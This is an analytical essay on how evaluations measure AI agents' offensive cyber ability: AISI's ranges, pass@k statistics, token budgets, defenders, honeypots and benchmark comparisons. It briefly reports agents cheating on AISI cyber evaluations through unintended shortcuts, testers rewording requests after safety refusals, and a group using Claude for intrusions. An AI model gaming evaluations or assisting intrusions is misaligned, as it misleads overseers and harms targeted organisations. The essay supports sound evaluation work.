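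Real steps vary in difficulty, so the average also depends on where the hard ones are. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI tested. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. On a range that ended at step 7, GLM-5.2 would have ranked as the most efficient model. AISI notes that these results cannot show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. Starting the model at the next step from a prepared state could help distinguish these explanations.

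The best run is the least stable measure because it tends to improve with more runs. A model with a 10% chance of finishing each run has a 41% chance of finishing at least once in five runs, 65% in ten and 79% in fifteen. Comparing models by their best runs is therefore fair only if they had the same number of runs.

Evaluators may need to check completed runs for cheating, which AISI reported finding in all its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026. If an agent reaches the goal through an unintended shortcut, the run may count as a success even though the agent has not shown that it could complete the steps it skipped. AISI's posts on the two ranges do not mention checking completed runs for cheating.

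### Fewer runs at high budgets

AISI plots the average number of completed steps against the number of tokens used. The number of runs behind each curve differs between models and sometimes changes partway along the curve:

| Models | Runs up to 10 million tokens | Runs up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 | 5 |
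| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview (April version) | 10 | 10 |

A change in the number of runs can move the curve of average steps completed even if no agent makes progress. If fifteen runs average 10 steps at 10 million tokens, and the five of them that continue average 12, the curve jumps from 10 to 12 at that point. If the five average 8 instead, the curve drops, although no run has lost a completed step. AISI marks the 10-million-token point with a dashed line to warn readers of the change.

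The average is also less certain past that line. Its standard error is about 1.7 times as large with five runs as with fifteen. But the shaded band around the curve, which extends from the worst run to the best, tends to get narrower because five runs are less likely to include an extreme result. If results follow a bell curve, the band is about a third narrower on average. A reader who mistakes it for a margin of error would conclude that the average had become more precise.

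Small samples also affect claims that a model has stopped improving. McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on The Last Ones with five runs each. They treat a curve as flat if it rises at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens over the last doubling of the budget, from 50 million to 100 million tokens. One extra step in one of the five runs would exceed that limit, so a flat curve means that no run completed another step in that range.

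The May version of Mythos Preview met this condition with an average below 32 steps, so its unfinished runs seem to have been stuck rather than slow. If so, a fresh run would probably help more than a higher token cap. But a completion rate of about 60% would leave only about two of the five runs unfinished, which is weak evidence for a general limit. AISI found that the April version was still improving at 100 million tokens.

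### What "first model to finish" means

Whether a model is the first to finish depends partly on how many opportunities earlier models had. According to AISI, no model has completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had at most 10 million per run, so their failure to finish does not show how they would have done with a larger budget, though their low step counts make success seem unlikely.

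The total amount of testing also grew. GPT-4o had at most 100 million tokens across ten runs of 10 million each, Claude Opus 4.5 had about 600 million, and Mythos Preview had 1 billion. Even if the three models had been equally capable, Mythos Preview would have been the most likely to produce the first completed run.

Five failures in five runs cannot rule out any true success rate below 52%, which is well above the 30% observed for the April version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.3-Codex and the other models with five long runs completed fewer steps on average than Opus 4.6, which is stronger evidence of lower ability than their failed runs.

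The fairest comparisons are with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had the same number of runs and the same budget as Mythos Preview. Neither finished, but chance could explain the difference in completion counts. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had been equally likely to finish, all three successes in their twenty combined runs would go to the same model about 21% of the time. Mythos Preview's higher average makes this explanation less likely. Being the first to finish therefore shows that Mythos Preview can complete the task under those conditions, but not that its predecessors had no chance.

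### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the goal. The range therefore has no fixed list of steps to count, and the published results focus on whether each run finished and what it cost.

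Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra finished 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never finished a run.

These results are much more informative than three successes in ten. The exact 95% confidence interval is 74–100% for 12 of 12 and 72–100% for 11 of 11. Leaving out the interrupted run is reasonable because the agent did not cause the interruption. Counting it as a failure would change GPT-6 Astra's interval to 62–99.8%, which still indicates a high success rate.

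Some coverage emphasised the best run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in just over five hours. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* explains that this was the fastest run and cost about $50. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the median was 42.6 hours and $429. The newer model was therefore clearly faster and cheaper, but it could not improve on the completion rate, which was already at its maximum.

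A setup error made the task easier than AISI had intended by letting the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, although they still had no login credentials. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better scaffold or a larger budget might improve the results. That reasoning applies to the easier task. The agents' success rate from the intended starting point could be lower, because they would also have had to break into the outer machines. AISI plans to test future agents from both outside and inside the network.

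Zero Energy also had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system to investigate alerts and respond. An agent could therefore continue after a mistake was detected, which may not be possible on the defended targets discussed in "Targets where a failed attempt cannot be undone".

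## Targets where a failed attempt cannot be undone

A failed step attempt on AISI's ranges uses little more than an agent's tokens and time, but on a defended network it can also close an open route. Besides the account lockouts described earlier, Wei and colleagues mention websites that block an attacker's address after a failed attack on their database. A failed attempt can also crash the service it targets, and the attacker then has to wait for someone to restart it.

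An alert can set the attacker back more than a locked account, which leaves other accounts to try. A defender who investigates an alert may disconnect machines, change passwords and find traces of earlier steps. If the defender removes the weakness the attacker used, the attacker may be unable to repeat those steps, even though a full reset would have allowed it to.

### A chance that failure ends the campaign

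The chain model can include these consequences through a probability d that each failed attempt at a step ends the campaign. In the earlier example with even odds at each of four steps, a d of 10% lowered the chance of finishing under full retention from 93% to 66%. The effect is much larger when the steps are hard, because the agent fails more often along the way.

Under full retention, each attempt at a step has three possible results. The agent passes with probability p, fails but can try again with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), or fails and loses the campaign with probability (1 − p)d. With no cap on attempts, it continues until it either passes or loses, so its chance of completing a chain of k steps is:

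[p / (p + (1 − p) × d)]^k

If p and d are both 10%, the agent has a 53% chance (0.1/0.19) of passing any one step and a 7.7% chance of passing all four. The table shows how its chance changes with the cap on step attempts.

| Cap on step attempts | Failures never end the campaign | One failure in ten ends the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 40 | 58% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 99% | 7.7% |
| No cap | 100% | 7.7% |

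Completing the chain takes 36 failures on average, nine at each step, but the campaign ends on average at the tenth failure. Raising the cap above 40 therefore barely improves the chance of completing the chain. Making failures harder to notice helps far more. If only one failure in a hundred ends the campaign, the chance with no cap rises to 71%. Under full reset, each failed run contains one failed step attempt, so the chance with no cap is p^k / (p^k + (1 − p^k) × d), where p is the chance that a step attempt succeeds, k is the number of steps and d is the chance that a failure ends the campaign. With d at 10%, that is 0.1% however large the budget.

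The model still overestimates the attacker's chances for two reasons. A defender who has seen several failures may watch more closely, so d can rise during the campaign. Defenders can also detect successful steps. If each of the first three successful steps also has a 10% chance of ending the campaign, the 7.7% falls to 5.6%.

Few evaluations record the data needed to estimate d. According to *StealthBench* (2026), existing benchmarks measure what an agent achieves but not how stealthily it does so. *StealthBench* uses a language model to judge stealth from the full record of a run. These judgments could roughly indicate how noticeable an agent's actions are, but only a test with a defender shows what happens after the defender notices them.

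### Tests with an active defender

*ZERO-APT* tests attackers against a defender that adapts. The attacker starts with an ordinary user's access to a Windows server. In each round of a run, the attacker acts and a language model playing the defender reads the server's logs. Another model, the judge, then decides whether the defender has enough evidence of an attack. If so, the judge disallows the round's results and forbids the detected actions, but the attacker keeps anything it learned about the server.

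The attacker can retry a failing command a limited number of times within a step, and then skips the step. A run lasts at most 8 to 12 rounds, depending on the scenario. The round limits are well above the longest runs in pilot tests, so they probably cut off few successes.

Four systems, all using Claude Opus 4.7, made 20 runs in each of five scenarios at each of three defender strengths. The weak defender reads noisy logs and has no detection rules. The medium defender has four detection rules and logs without background activity. The strong defender has the same rules and logs, plus a description of the attacker's techniques.

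| Attacking system | Weak defender | Medium defender | Strong defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ZERO-APT* | 94% | 77% | 52% |
| Claude Code | 94% | 63% | 37% |
| PentestGPT, with a person entering its commands | 70% | 41% | 12% |
| Aurora | 84% | 20% | 0% |

Aurora writes its whole attack in advance and cannot change it after a detection. It does better than PentestGPT against the weak defender but worse against the medium and strong ones, so a test without effective detection would rank these two systems in the wrong order for a defended target. The paper's overall success rate of 79% for its own system combines three scenarios with the medium defender, one with the strong and one with the weak. Against the strong defender alone, the rate is 52%.

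Even the 52% reflects help that a real attacker would rarely get. The defender detects attacks but never responds to them, so in four of the five scenarios a detected attacker loses a round and some of its options but can continue the campaign. In the fifth, a covert data theft, a single detection compromises the mission. The judge also gives the attacker the evidence that the defender found, which the attacker uses to plan its next round. When the team removed this feedback and merged the attacker's planning components into one, the overall success rate fell from 79% to 42%, though the experiment does not show how much each change contributed. However, the medium and strong defenders read logs that contain only the attacker's activity, which makes detection easier than on a busy network.

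Defenders that do respond can lower attackers' success much further. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent on the same simulated networks with and without defending agents. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag without a defender and none when a defending agent had administrator access to all the machines. In a company scenario, the defender cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker threefold.

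These results do not isolate the penalty for a failed attempt, because the defending agents also repaired weaknesses. Repairs lower p, while detection and response raise d. The outcome also depends on the defender's skill. When a smaller model defended the company network, it noticed the attacker sooner but made serious mistakes, including locking itself out. The attacker then compromised 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Most of the team works for two security companies, so an independent replication would be valuable.

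### Effort spent on decoys

Defenders also set up honeypots, which are monitored decoy machines. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a pool of 8 decoys and 12 real machines with known weaknesses. The agent had between $1 and $5 to spend on model use in each campaign, including anything it spent on decoys. The team ran three campaigns at each budget for each of three ways of choosing targets: picking machines at random, giving every machine an equal share of the money, and ranking machines by several factors, including signs that they were decoys and how much the agent had already spent on them.

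| Budget | Random choice | Equal shares | Ranked choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| $3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| $4 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| $5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The figures are the average number of real machines the agent broke into per campaign. The agent could break into only four of the twelve, so at $5 the ranked method came close to the maximum. Over the three campaigns run in each setting at $5, the agent broke into 11 machines in total with the ranked method, against 9 and 7 with the others, which is modest evidence that ranking helps.

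With a $5 budget, each method spent only about 4% on decoys, so most of the difference between methods must come from how they divided the rest. When Xie and colleagues removed the rule that lowers a machine's priority as spending on it rises, the average at $5 fell from 3.7 machines to 0.3. Without some limit per target, an agent can spend its whole budget on one machine it will never break into.

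The study penalises the attacker for time wasted on decoys but not for being detected. Its defenders are passive, and at $5 the ranked method still attacked 58% of the decoys that it had not screened out at the start. On a monitored network, the first of these attacks could alert the defenders and end the campaign. The agent recognised decoys using a difference that the team had built into the test network, so an agent on another network might waste more time on them.

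### Agents and people on undefended challenges

RAND, a research organisation, has compared agents with people on the same attack challenges. The first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), was a randomised trial with 157 participants, half of whom could use AI chatbots. Nearly all failed to complete the harder chains of steps, with or without AI.

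In a second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, while people had had eight hours. All the challenges together cost less than $20. A person wrote simple prompts, using no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

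The comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from better models or from letting the model act directly, because both changed. Participants in the trial who had AI access used chatbots from 2025, and half of them had at least one request refused.

RAND also saw one agent save time and money by using progress that a different model had left behind on a target. That agent's result is therefore a poor measure of what it could do from a clean start. A stateful target can also help an attacker, since a breach that nobody has fully repaired gives the next attacker a head start.

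Sperisen and colleagues conclude that challenges without defenders may soon be too easy to measure further progress, and call for tests in which active defenders can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that such tests are more complex and expensive, and that results depend on how good the defenders are. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between rigour and realism in existing research on agents that carry out attacks. Its own tests use a live network of several machines running security software.

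### Which budget suits a risk assessment

One side of the debate about budgets argues that success after unlimited retries overstates the danger to a defended network. The chain model supports this where failures are easy to notice. With 100 attempts, the agent in the example finishes 99% of the time if failures have no consequences, and 7.7% of the time if one in ten failures ends the campaign. AISI limits its own conclusions for a related reason. CyberScoop reports that AISI described Claude Mythos Preview as "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks by itself, and noted that its ranges lack defences common in real networks.

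Others argue that a single run understates the danger because an attacker can prepare beforehand, for instance on a replica of the kind Wei and colleagues describe. Wei and colleagues trained a model on 33 of its own successful runs from a set of practice tasks, and its single-run success also rose on tasks outside that set. Both sets came from the same competition, so an attacker with a less accurate replica might gain less.

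In the chain model, rehearsal raises p rather than the number of attempts. With d at 10% and no cap on attempts, raising p from 10% to 50% increases the chance of completing four steps from 7.7% to 68%, far more than any number of extra attempts could. Using more computation can have a similar effect. An agent can use millions of tokens to study what it has already collected without sending anything to the target, so a larger token budget does not always mean a greater risk of detection.

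Wei and colleagues argue that stateful and non-stateful settings need separate assessments because attackers can improve their chances differently in each. They therefore use pass@1 for stateful targets and pass@k for non-stateful ones. They also recommend that evaluators increase the number of runs and turns until the success rate stops rising, and show that it has.

This rule is better than using one budget for every purpose, but a whole operation often fits neither category. An attacker might copy a file from a live network, take as long as needed to analyse it, and then return to the network with the result. If one of the four steps in the example allows unlimited private retries, the chance of completing the chain rises from 7.7% to 14.6%. Evaluators would therefore get a more realistic estimate by deciding for each step whether the attacker could repeat it unnoticed.

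### Attempts spread across targets

An attacker who loses one target can move to another, where the earlier failures may have had no effect. If the agent in the example has a 7.7% chance of breaching each of 30 similar targets, and the results are independent, it has a 91% chance of breaching at least one. The 7.7% figure is more useful to a company that wants to know whether it can withstand an attack, and the 91% figure is more useful to a government that wants to know whether any attack will succeed.

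Treating attempts on different targets as independent is a strong assumption. Organisations that use the same security supplier can learn from one another's alerts, which lowers the attacker's chances against later targets. A weakness in widely used software raises those chances, because an attack that works on one target may work on many.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, designated GTG-1002, that used Claude to spread intrusion attempts across roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Joshua Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Breaking Defense (2025) that he doubted Claude would help much with a very intricate, custom-made attack, but that it "would be useful for attacks at scale".

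If "a handful" means between three and six, the group succeeded against 10% to 20% of its targets, but this figure isn't comparable to a benchmark success rate. People chose the targets, and Anthropic doesn't report how difficult they were or how many attempts each received. People also approved important decisions during the attacks, so the successes were not Claude's alone. Anthropic can see only how the group used Claude, and may have missed intrusions that the group completed with other tools. It also banned the group's accounts as it found them, which may have stopped some attacks before they succeeded or failed.

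## The limits published evaluations set, and whether their success rates can be compared

Two evaluations with nearly the same success rate can measure very different things. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (Isozaki, Shrestha et al., 2024) tested the open-weight model Llama 3.1 on 13 practice machines, where the model passed 65 of 152 steps (43%). *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Sol on keeping access to a machine that an attacker has already entered, and the model completed 86 of 203 tasks (42%).

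Llama 3.1 had at least five tries at nearly every step, and a person helped carry out its instructions. Whenever it failed a step, the evaluators told it the answer and let it continue. It failed at least one step on every machine. GPT-5.6 Sol had three runs at each task, acted by itself, and succeeded only if its access survived events such as a restart and the loss of its original login.

### What each evaluation allows

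The table compares these two evaluations with *PentestEval* and *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024). The capture-the-flag tasks in *Cybench* come in two versions, one with guiding questions and one without.

| Evaluation | What the agent attempts | Limit | What happens after a failure | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, unguided | A whole task | A fixed number of turns and one answer | A wrong answer ends the run | None |
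| Zhang and colleagues, with subtasks | A series of questions | A fixed number of turns and one answer per question | The agent goes on to the next question and keeps its memory | The questions |
| Isozaki and colleagues | A series of steps | Usually five tries per step | The agent learns the right command and its result, then goes on | A person carries out some actions |
| *PentestEval*, whole operations | A whole operation | Each system's own limits | Each system's own rules apply | A profile of the target |
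| Chen and colleagues | A whole task | 40 turns and 160 messages | The agent continues in the same environment until the run ends | Access to the machine |

A benchmark's name often identifies only its tasks, so a reader who sees just the name and a percentage can't tell how many tries the agent had. Wei and colleagues ran their own agent 12 times on each Cybench task, with turn limits they chose, but their results and the original ones are both "Cybench scores". The same applies to the 200 tasks that *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) provides for other researchers to use.

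When a Cybench task is split into subtasks, the agent answers a series of questions that lead towards the flag. The answer to the last question is the flag, so Zhang and colleagues can compare success on that question with success on the unguided task. In one published example, GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, including the last, so it scored 100% on the guided task and 80% on the questions.

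The difference between guided and unguided success comes from both the hints and the turn limits. Each guided question has its own turn limit, so an agent that answers five questions may get more turns in total than one that attempts the whole task. To measure only the effect of the hints, an evaluator would give both versions the same total number of turns.

An agent also gains less from a higher turn limit if it can't remember what it learned in earlier turns. The Cybench agent sees its original instructions and its last three turns. It can keep an earlier discovery by restating it in each response, but loses it if it stops. Isozaki and colleagues saw a similar problem with GPT-4o, which had forgotten that a login service existed by the time it obtained the password.

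### Five tries per step

A summary such as "five tries per step" leaves out several of Isozaki and colleagues' rules. The model gets ten tries at the second step, an initial survey of the machine. For a later step that consists of several smaller ones, it gets five tries at each of them. If the model skips a step that it needs later, it fails the skipped step with zero tries.

Some exchanges with the model do not count as tries. The tester can ask the model to clarify vague advice, or show it the output of a command that failed because of a small error. If the model refuses for safety reasons, the tester rewords the request and does not count the refusal. Two models with five tries each can therefore receive different amounts of feedback.

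Llama 3.1 passed 43% of steps and GPT-4o 34%, but Isozaki and colleagues suggest that the test format may have favoured Llama 3.1, because its advice was more general and they had to ask it more often what exactly to do. They also noticed that GPT-4o tended to repeat a failed approach through all five tries, while Llama 3.1 changed course more readily. A model that varies its approach gains more from extra tries, so Llama 3.1's lead might be smaller if each step allowed only one.

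Chance could also explain much of the gap. Each model ran the benchmark once, and the gap is about 1.5 standard errors if every step counts as a separate sample.

In this benchmark, the evaluators supply the answer after a failure, so the model attempts every step of every machine, including those it could not have reached by itself. The benchmark therefore resembles a milestone test with one observation per step. PentestGPT's original evaluation stopped at the first failed step on each machine, so it gives less information about later steps.

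Ignoring everything after the first failure on each machine converts a record made under the more generous rule to the stricter one. Counted this way, neither model completes any of the 13 machines. This is unsurprising at a 43% success rate per step. If the steps were independent and equally hard, an agent would complete a four-step machine about 3% of the time and a 21-step machine almost never.

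### Different limits for each system

*PentestEval* compares several penetration-testing systems on 12 simulated targets, with three runs per target. Every system based on a language model uses GPT-4o and receives the same profile of the target, which standard scanning tools prepared in advance. This removes two common sources of difference, but the success rates therefore leave out the first stage of an attack.

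The systems do not share a budget:

| System | Limits in whole-operation tests | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, with a person | None fixed; the person decides when to stop | 39% |
| PentestGPT, automated | None fixed | 31% |
| Fixed sequence of modules | Five revisions of each exploit | 31% |
| VulnBot | Five interactions for each of three roles | 6% |
| PentestAgent | 10 commands for reconnaissance and 100 for exploitation | 3% |

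The fixed sequence makes an attempt for every weakness it selects, so if it selects ten, it can make ten initial attempts and up to 50 revisions. VulnBot gets at most 15 interactions in total. These limits have no common unit, because an interaction may contain more work than a revision. Even so, the systems clearly did not have equal opportunities.

The limits do not explain the whole ranking. PentestAgent was allowed far more commands than VulnBot was allowed interactions, yet it succeeded less often. In one scenario, every system received the same source code from the target, and PentestAgent missed the clue that the fixed sequence used. More commands might not have helped there. The results fairly compare the systems as their developers set them up, but they cannot show how much of each difference comes from the system's design.

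*PentestEval* also separately tests exploit revision, giving a model up to five chances to correct a faulty program. The average success rate is about 60%, but a revision counts as a success if the corrected program runs without syntax errors, whether or not the attack works. This rate therefore cannot be used as the chance of passing an attack step within five tries.

### Fixed limits and repeated errors

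Chen and colleagues limit every agent to 40 turns and 160 messages. If each turn produces two messages, an agent reaches the turn limit after 80 messages. The message limit would matter only for an agent that produced more than four messages per turn.

They retry a run at most twice if it fails because of a temporary infrastructure error. Such a retry replaces a faulty test rather than giving the agent another chance after its own mistake. The distinction can be difficult to apply when the agent crashes the target. Classing that crash as an infrastructure error would remove one of the risks that a real attacker faces.

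Evaluations also differ in how they handle refusals. *PentestEval* reran tests in which the model refused to take part, but refusals occurred in only 6 of 648 runs at the exploit stages, too few to change the results much. Chen and colleagues left 22 of 203 tasks out of one scaffold's success rate because its safety rules blocked all three runs on each. Excluding that many tasks can change which scaffold appears better, as one of the comparisons below shows.

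### Points for partial progress

Several benchmarks also award partial credit, but in different ways. The Cybench question score counts every correct answer, even if the agent got an earlier question wrong. Chen and colleagues use six levels, and an agent gets credit for a level only if it has also passed all the previous ones.

An agent that fails only the second of five stages would score 80% under the Cybench rule and 20% under the other rule. A higher partial score may therefore come from a more generous scoring rule instead of more progress.

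*AutoPenBench* (2024) lists the commands an agent needs to carry out and groups them into stages of a penetration test. A language model then reads the record of the run to find which commands the agent completed, and a person can correct the model's mistakes. Unlike the guided version of Cybench, this scoring gives the agent no help, but the result depends on how accurately the model and the person interpret the record.

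Partial scores help show where agents fail. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol reached the first level in 75% of tasks and the second in 56%, the largest drop between consecutive levels. But a 75% score at the first level does not show that the agent was three-quarters of the way to success, because the levels differ in difficulty.

### Converting between different numbers of runs

If an evaluation reports how many times an agent succeeded at each task, readers can apply the standard pass@k formula to each task and average the results. This gives the success rate for any number of runs up to the number made. An overall average is not enough for this calculation.

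As in the ten-task example earlier, two agents can both have a pass@1 of 30%, but with ten runs, one would still be at 30% and the other at 97%.

If the average single-run success rate across tasks is p, and runs at each task are independent, pass@k is between p and 1 − (1 − p)^k. It reaches the upper limit when every task has the same chance of success, and stays at p, however many runs are allowed, when the agent either always succeeds or always fails at each task.

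GPT-5.6 Sol's 42.4% is a pass@3 result, so its average single-run success rate could be anywhere between 17% and 42%, before allowing for sampling error.

Two agents can sometimes be compared even when their success rates were measured with different attempt limits. Suppose Agent A has a pass@1 of 35% and Agent B has a pass@5 of 30% on the same tasks. Agent A's pass@5 must be at least 35%, and Agent B's pass@1 can be at most 30%, so A is ahead for both one run and five. If B's pass@5 were 60%, the averages alone would not show which agent is ahead for either one run or five.

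Published results fall in different parts of the possible range. Isozaki and colleagues cite an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which an agent given information about known weaknesses exploited them in 40% of cases with one trial and 87% with five. The possible range for five trials was 40% to 92%, so retries helped almost as much as they could. In *PentestEval*, the fixed sequence of modules succeeded in 31% of single runs and solved 33% of scenarios at least once in three runs. The possible range for three runs was 31% to 67%, so retries barely helped.

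### Two systems with the same average

The automated version of PentestGPT also succeeded in 31% of single runs. *PentestEval* reports how many scenarios each system solved in all three runs, in only some, and in none, which is just enough to recover the full counts.

A success rate of 31% means 11 successes in 36 runs. Automated PentestGPT solved one scenario in all three runs and five others in one or two runs. Those five must account for the other eight successes, so it solved three of them twice and two of them once. The fixed sequence solved three scenarios in all three runs and a fourth in only some runs, which must have been two runs to bring the total to 11.

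| Measure | Automated PentestGPT | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 31% | 31% |
| At least one of two runs succeeds | 44% | 33% |
| At least one of three runs succeeds | 50% | 33% |
| All three runs succeed | 8% | 25% |

Automated PentestGPT would be more useful to an attacker who can retry on a fresh copy of the target, while the fixed sequence would be more useful to a security team that needs a test to work reliably. Both systems average 31%, so the average doesn't show this difference. With only 12 scenarios, chance could explain why one system solved six and the other four.

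These counts are not enough to calculate results for ten runs. Automated PentestGPT never solved six of the scenarios, but an agent with a 63% chance of success on each run would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. PentestGPT might be unable to solve some of those six scenarios, but it might solve others with only one or two more runs.

Counts also let readers check a published average. The 67% success rate mentioned earlier, for the version in which experts supplied the answers for the intermediate stages, does not match its counts. *PentestEval* reports that this version solved seven scenarios in all three runs and the other five in one or two, which makes at least 26 successes in 36 runs, or 72%. The two versions with less expert help have reported success rates of 50% and 53%, but their counts imply at least 56% and 58%.

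The error could be in the averages or the counts. Both sets of figures support the conclusion that expert answers improved performance, but the exact size of the gain will remain uncertain until the run-by-run results are available.

### Converting between budgets and reset rules

An evaluator can often find the result for a shorter budget by checking when each successful run reached its goal, as in the success curves described earlier. This works well for a hidden flag, because the record shows when the agent found it. It is harder when the evaluator tests for success after the run.

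Chen and colleagues wait until the agent has finished before testing whether access survives, so the log of a 40-turn run does not show whether the agent would already have passed at turn 20. To find out, an evaluator would need to save the environment at turn 20 and test a copy, or rebuild it by repeating the agent's first 20 turns.

If VulnBot stops after 15 interactions, its record doesn't show what it would have done in the sixteenth, and no recalculation can supply that. An evaluator can estimate what would have happened from other runs, or continue the run from a saved state, but either requires more than the published success rate.

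Success rates are also hard to compare when limits are set in different units. One agent may use 100,000 tokens in forty turns, and another may use a million. To compare their success under the same token budget, a reader needs to know how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. The average number of tokens per run is not enough, because a few long failures can account for most of the tokens.

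Results with rollback are even harder to convert. In the four-step example used earlier, an agent with a 50% chance of passing each step has a 93% chance of finishing within twelve attempts under full retention, but only a 6% chance in a single run that ends at the first failure. An agent that always passes three steps and has a 25% chance at the fourth has a 92% chance under full retention and a 25% chance in a single run. If the result depends on one hidden factor that stays the same for the whole campaign, the single-run chance could be as high as 93%.

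A complete record of step attempts partly solves this problem, because the evaluator can calculate the agent's success rate without retries by counting the runs in which it passed every step on the first try. This assumes the agent did not take more risks because it knew it could try again.

The reverse calculation needs more assumptions. If every run ends at its first failure, the record has no data on how the agent would have recovered, and it may include very few attempts at the later steps. An evaluator who is unsure which rule readers will need can collect more information by letting the agent continue after a failure and recording where it first failed.

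### Published comparisons

The table shows what four comparisons can support once their different rules are taken into account.

| Comparison | Published success rates | Main difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without and with defences | 40.6% and 13.3% | Security controls | Sound |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in two scaffolds | 40.4% and 43.7% | Scaffold and excluded tasks | Sound after recalculation |
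| GPT-5.6 Sol in two scaffolds | 42.4% and 44.8% | Scaffold and excluded tasks | Undecided without results for each task |
| VulnBot in two papers | 6% and 44% | Tasks and limits | Unsound |

The cleanest comparison is between runs with and without defences. Chen and colleagues tested five agents on the same 128 tasks, with the same scaffold, limits and number of runs, and changed only whether the security controls were on. Success rates fell for all five agents with the controls on. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 40.6% to 13.3%, and the rate for Kimi K2.6, the weakest agent, fell from 18.8% to 5.5%.

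The conclusion also holds for single runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass@3 implies a single-run success rate of at least 16% without defences and at most 13% with them. The ranges for the other four agents do not overlap either, though none of these ranges allow for sampling error. The defences block certain actions but do not monitor the agent or respond to its failures, so the comparison does not show how an active security team would change the result.

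Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with a common research scaffold and with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own programming tool. It completed 86 of 203 tasks (42.4%) with the first and 81 of 181 (44.8%) with the second. Codex CLI's success rate is higher, but it leaves out the 22 tasks that the tool's safety rules blocked in all three runs, so the two rates cover different sets of tasks.

If those 22 tasks count as failures, the success rate with Codex CLI falls to 39.9%, below the research scaffold's. This is the right figure for someone who wants to know what an attacker can do with Codex CLI as it is. A researcher who wants to know how well Codex CLI works when its safety rules do not interfere would compare both scaffolds on the other 181 tasks.

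The published totals are not enough to make that comparison. With the research scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol might have completed anywhere from none to all of the 22 excluded tasks. Its success rate on the remaining 181 could therefore be anywhere from 35% to 48%, a range that includes the Codex CLI figure. A list of the tasks the agent completed with each scaffold would make the comparison possible.

The same calculation gives a clearer answer for Claude Sonnet 5, which completed 82 of 203 tasks with the research scaffold and 86 of 197 with Claude Code. If the six excluded tasks count as failures, Claude Code is ahead by 42.4% to 40.4%. If they are left out for both, Claude Code's rate is 43.7% and the research scaffold's is between 38.6% and 41.6%, depending on how many of the six it completed. Claude Code is ahead either way, but chance could explain a difference of four tasks.

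Some blocked runs may still affect these figures, because a task is excluded only if the safety rules blocked all three runs. A task with two blocked runs would remain in the total, and the agent would have only one real chance to complete it. The number of blocked runs on each task would show how often this happened.

VulnBot succeeded in 6% of runs in *PentestEval* and 44% in the evaluation by Wang and colleagues. The two papers used different targets, and *PentestEval* allowed 15 interactions while Wang and colleagues allowed 40 rounds. The difference in success rates therefore does not show that VulnBot had improved or that either paper had made an error.

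VulnBot's successful runs in the evaluation by Wang and colleagues took 23.6 rounds on average. If a round is similar to an interaction, a limit of 15 interactions would have prevented some of those successes. But the two units may differ, and the targets in *PentestEval* may also be harder, so the results cannot show how much of the gap in success rates comes from the limit.

### Separating the budget from other causes

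Running VulnBot on both sets of targets with both limits could separate these causes. Suppose that raising the limit from 15 to 40 interactions increased success from 6% to 10% on the first set and from 20% to 44% on the second. Changing the targets would then add 14 percentage points at the lower limit and 34 at the higher one. No single correction for the limit would work, because the extra interactions would help more on one set than on the other.

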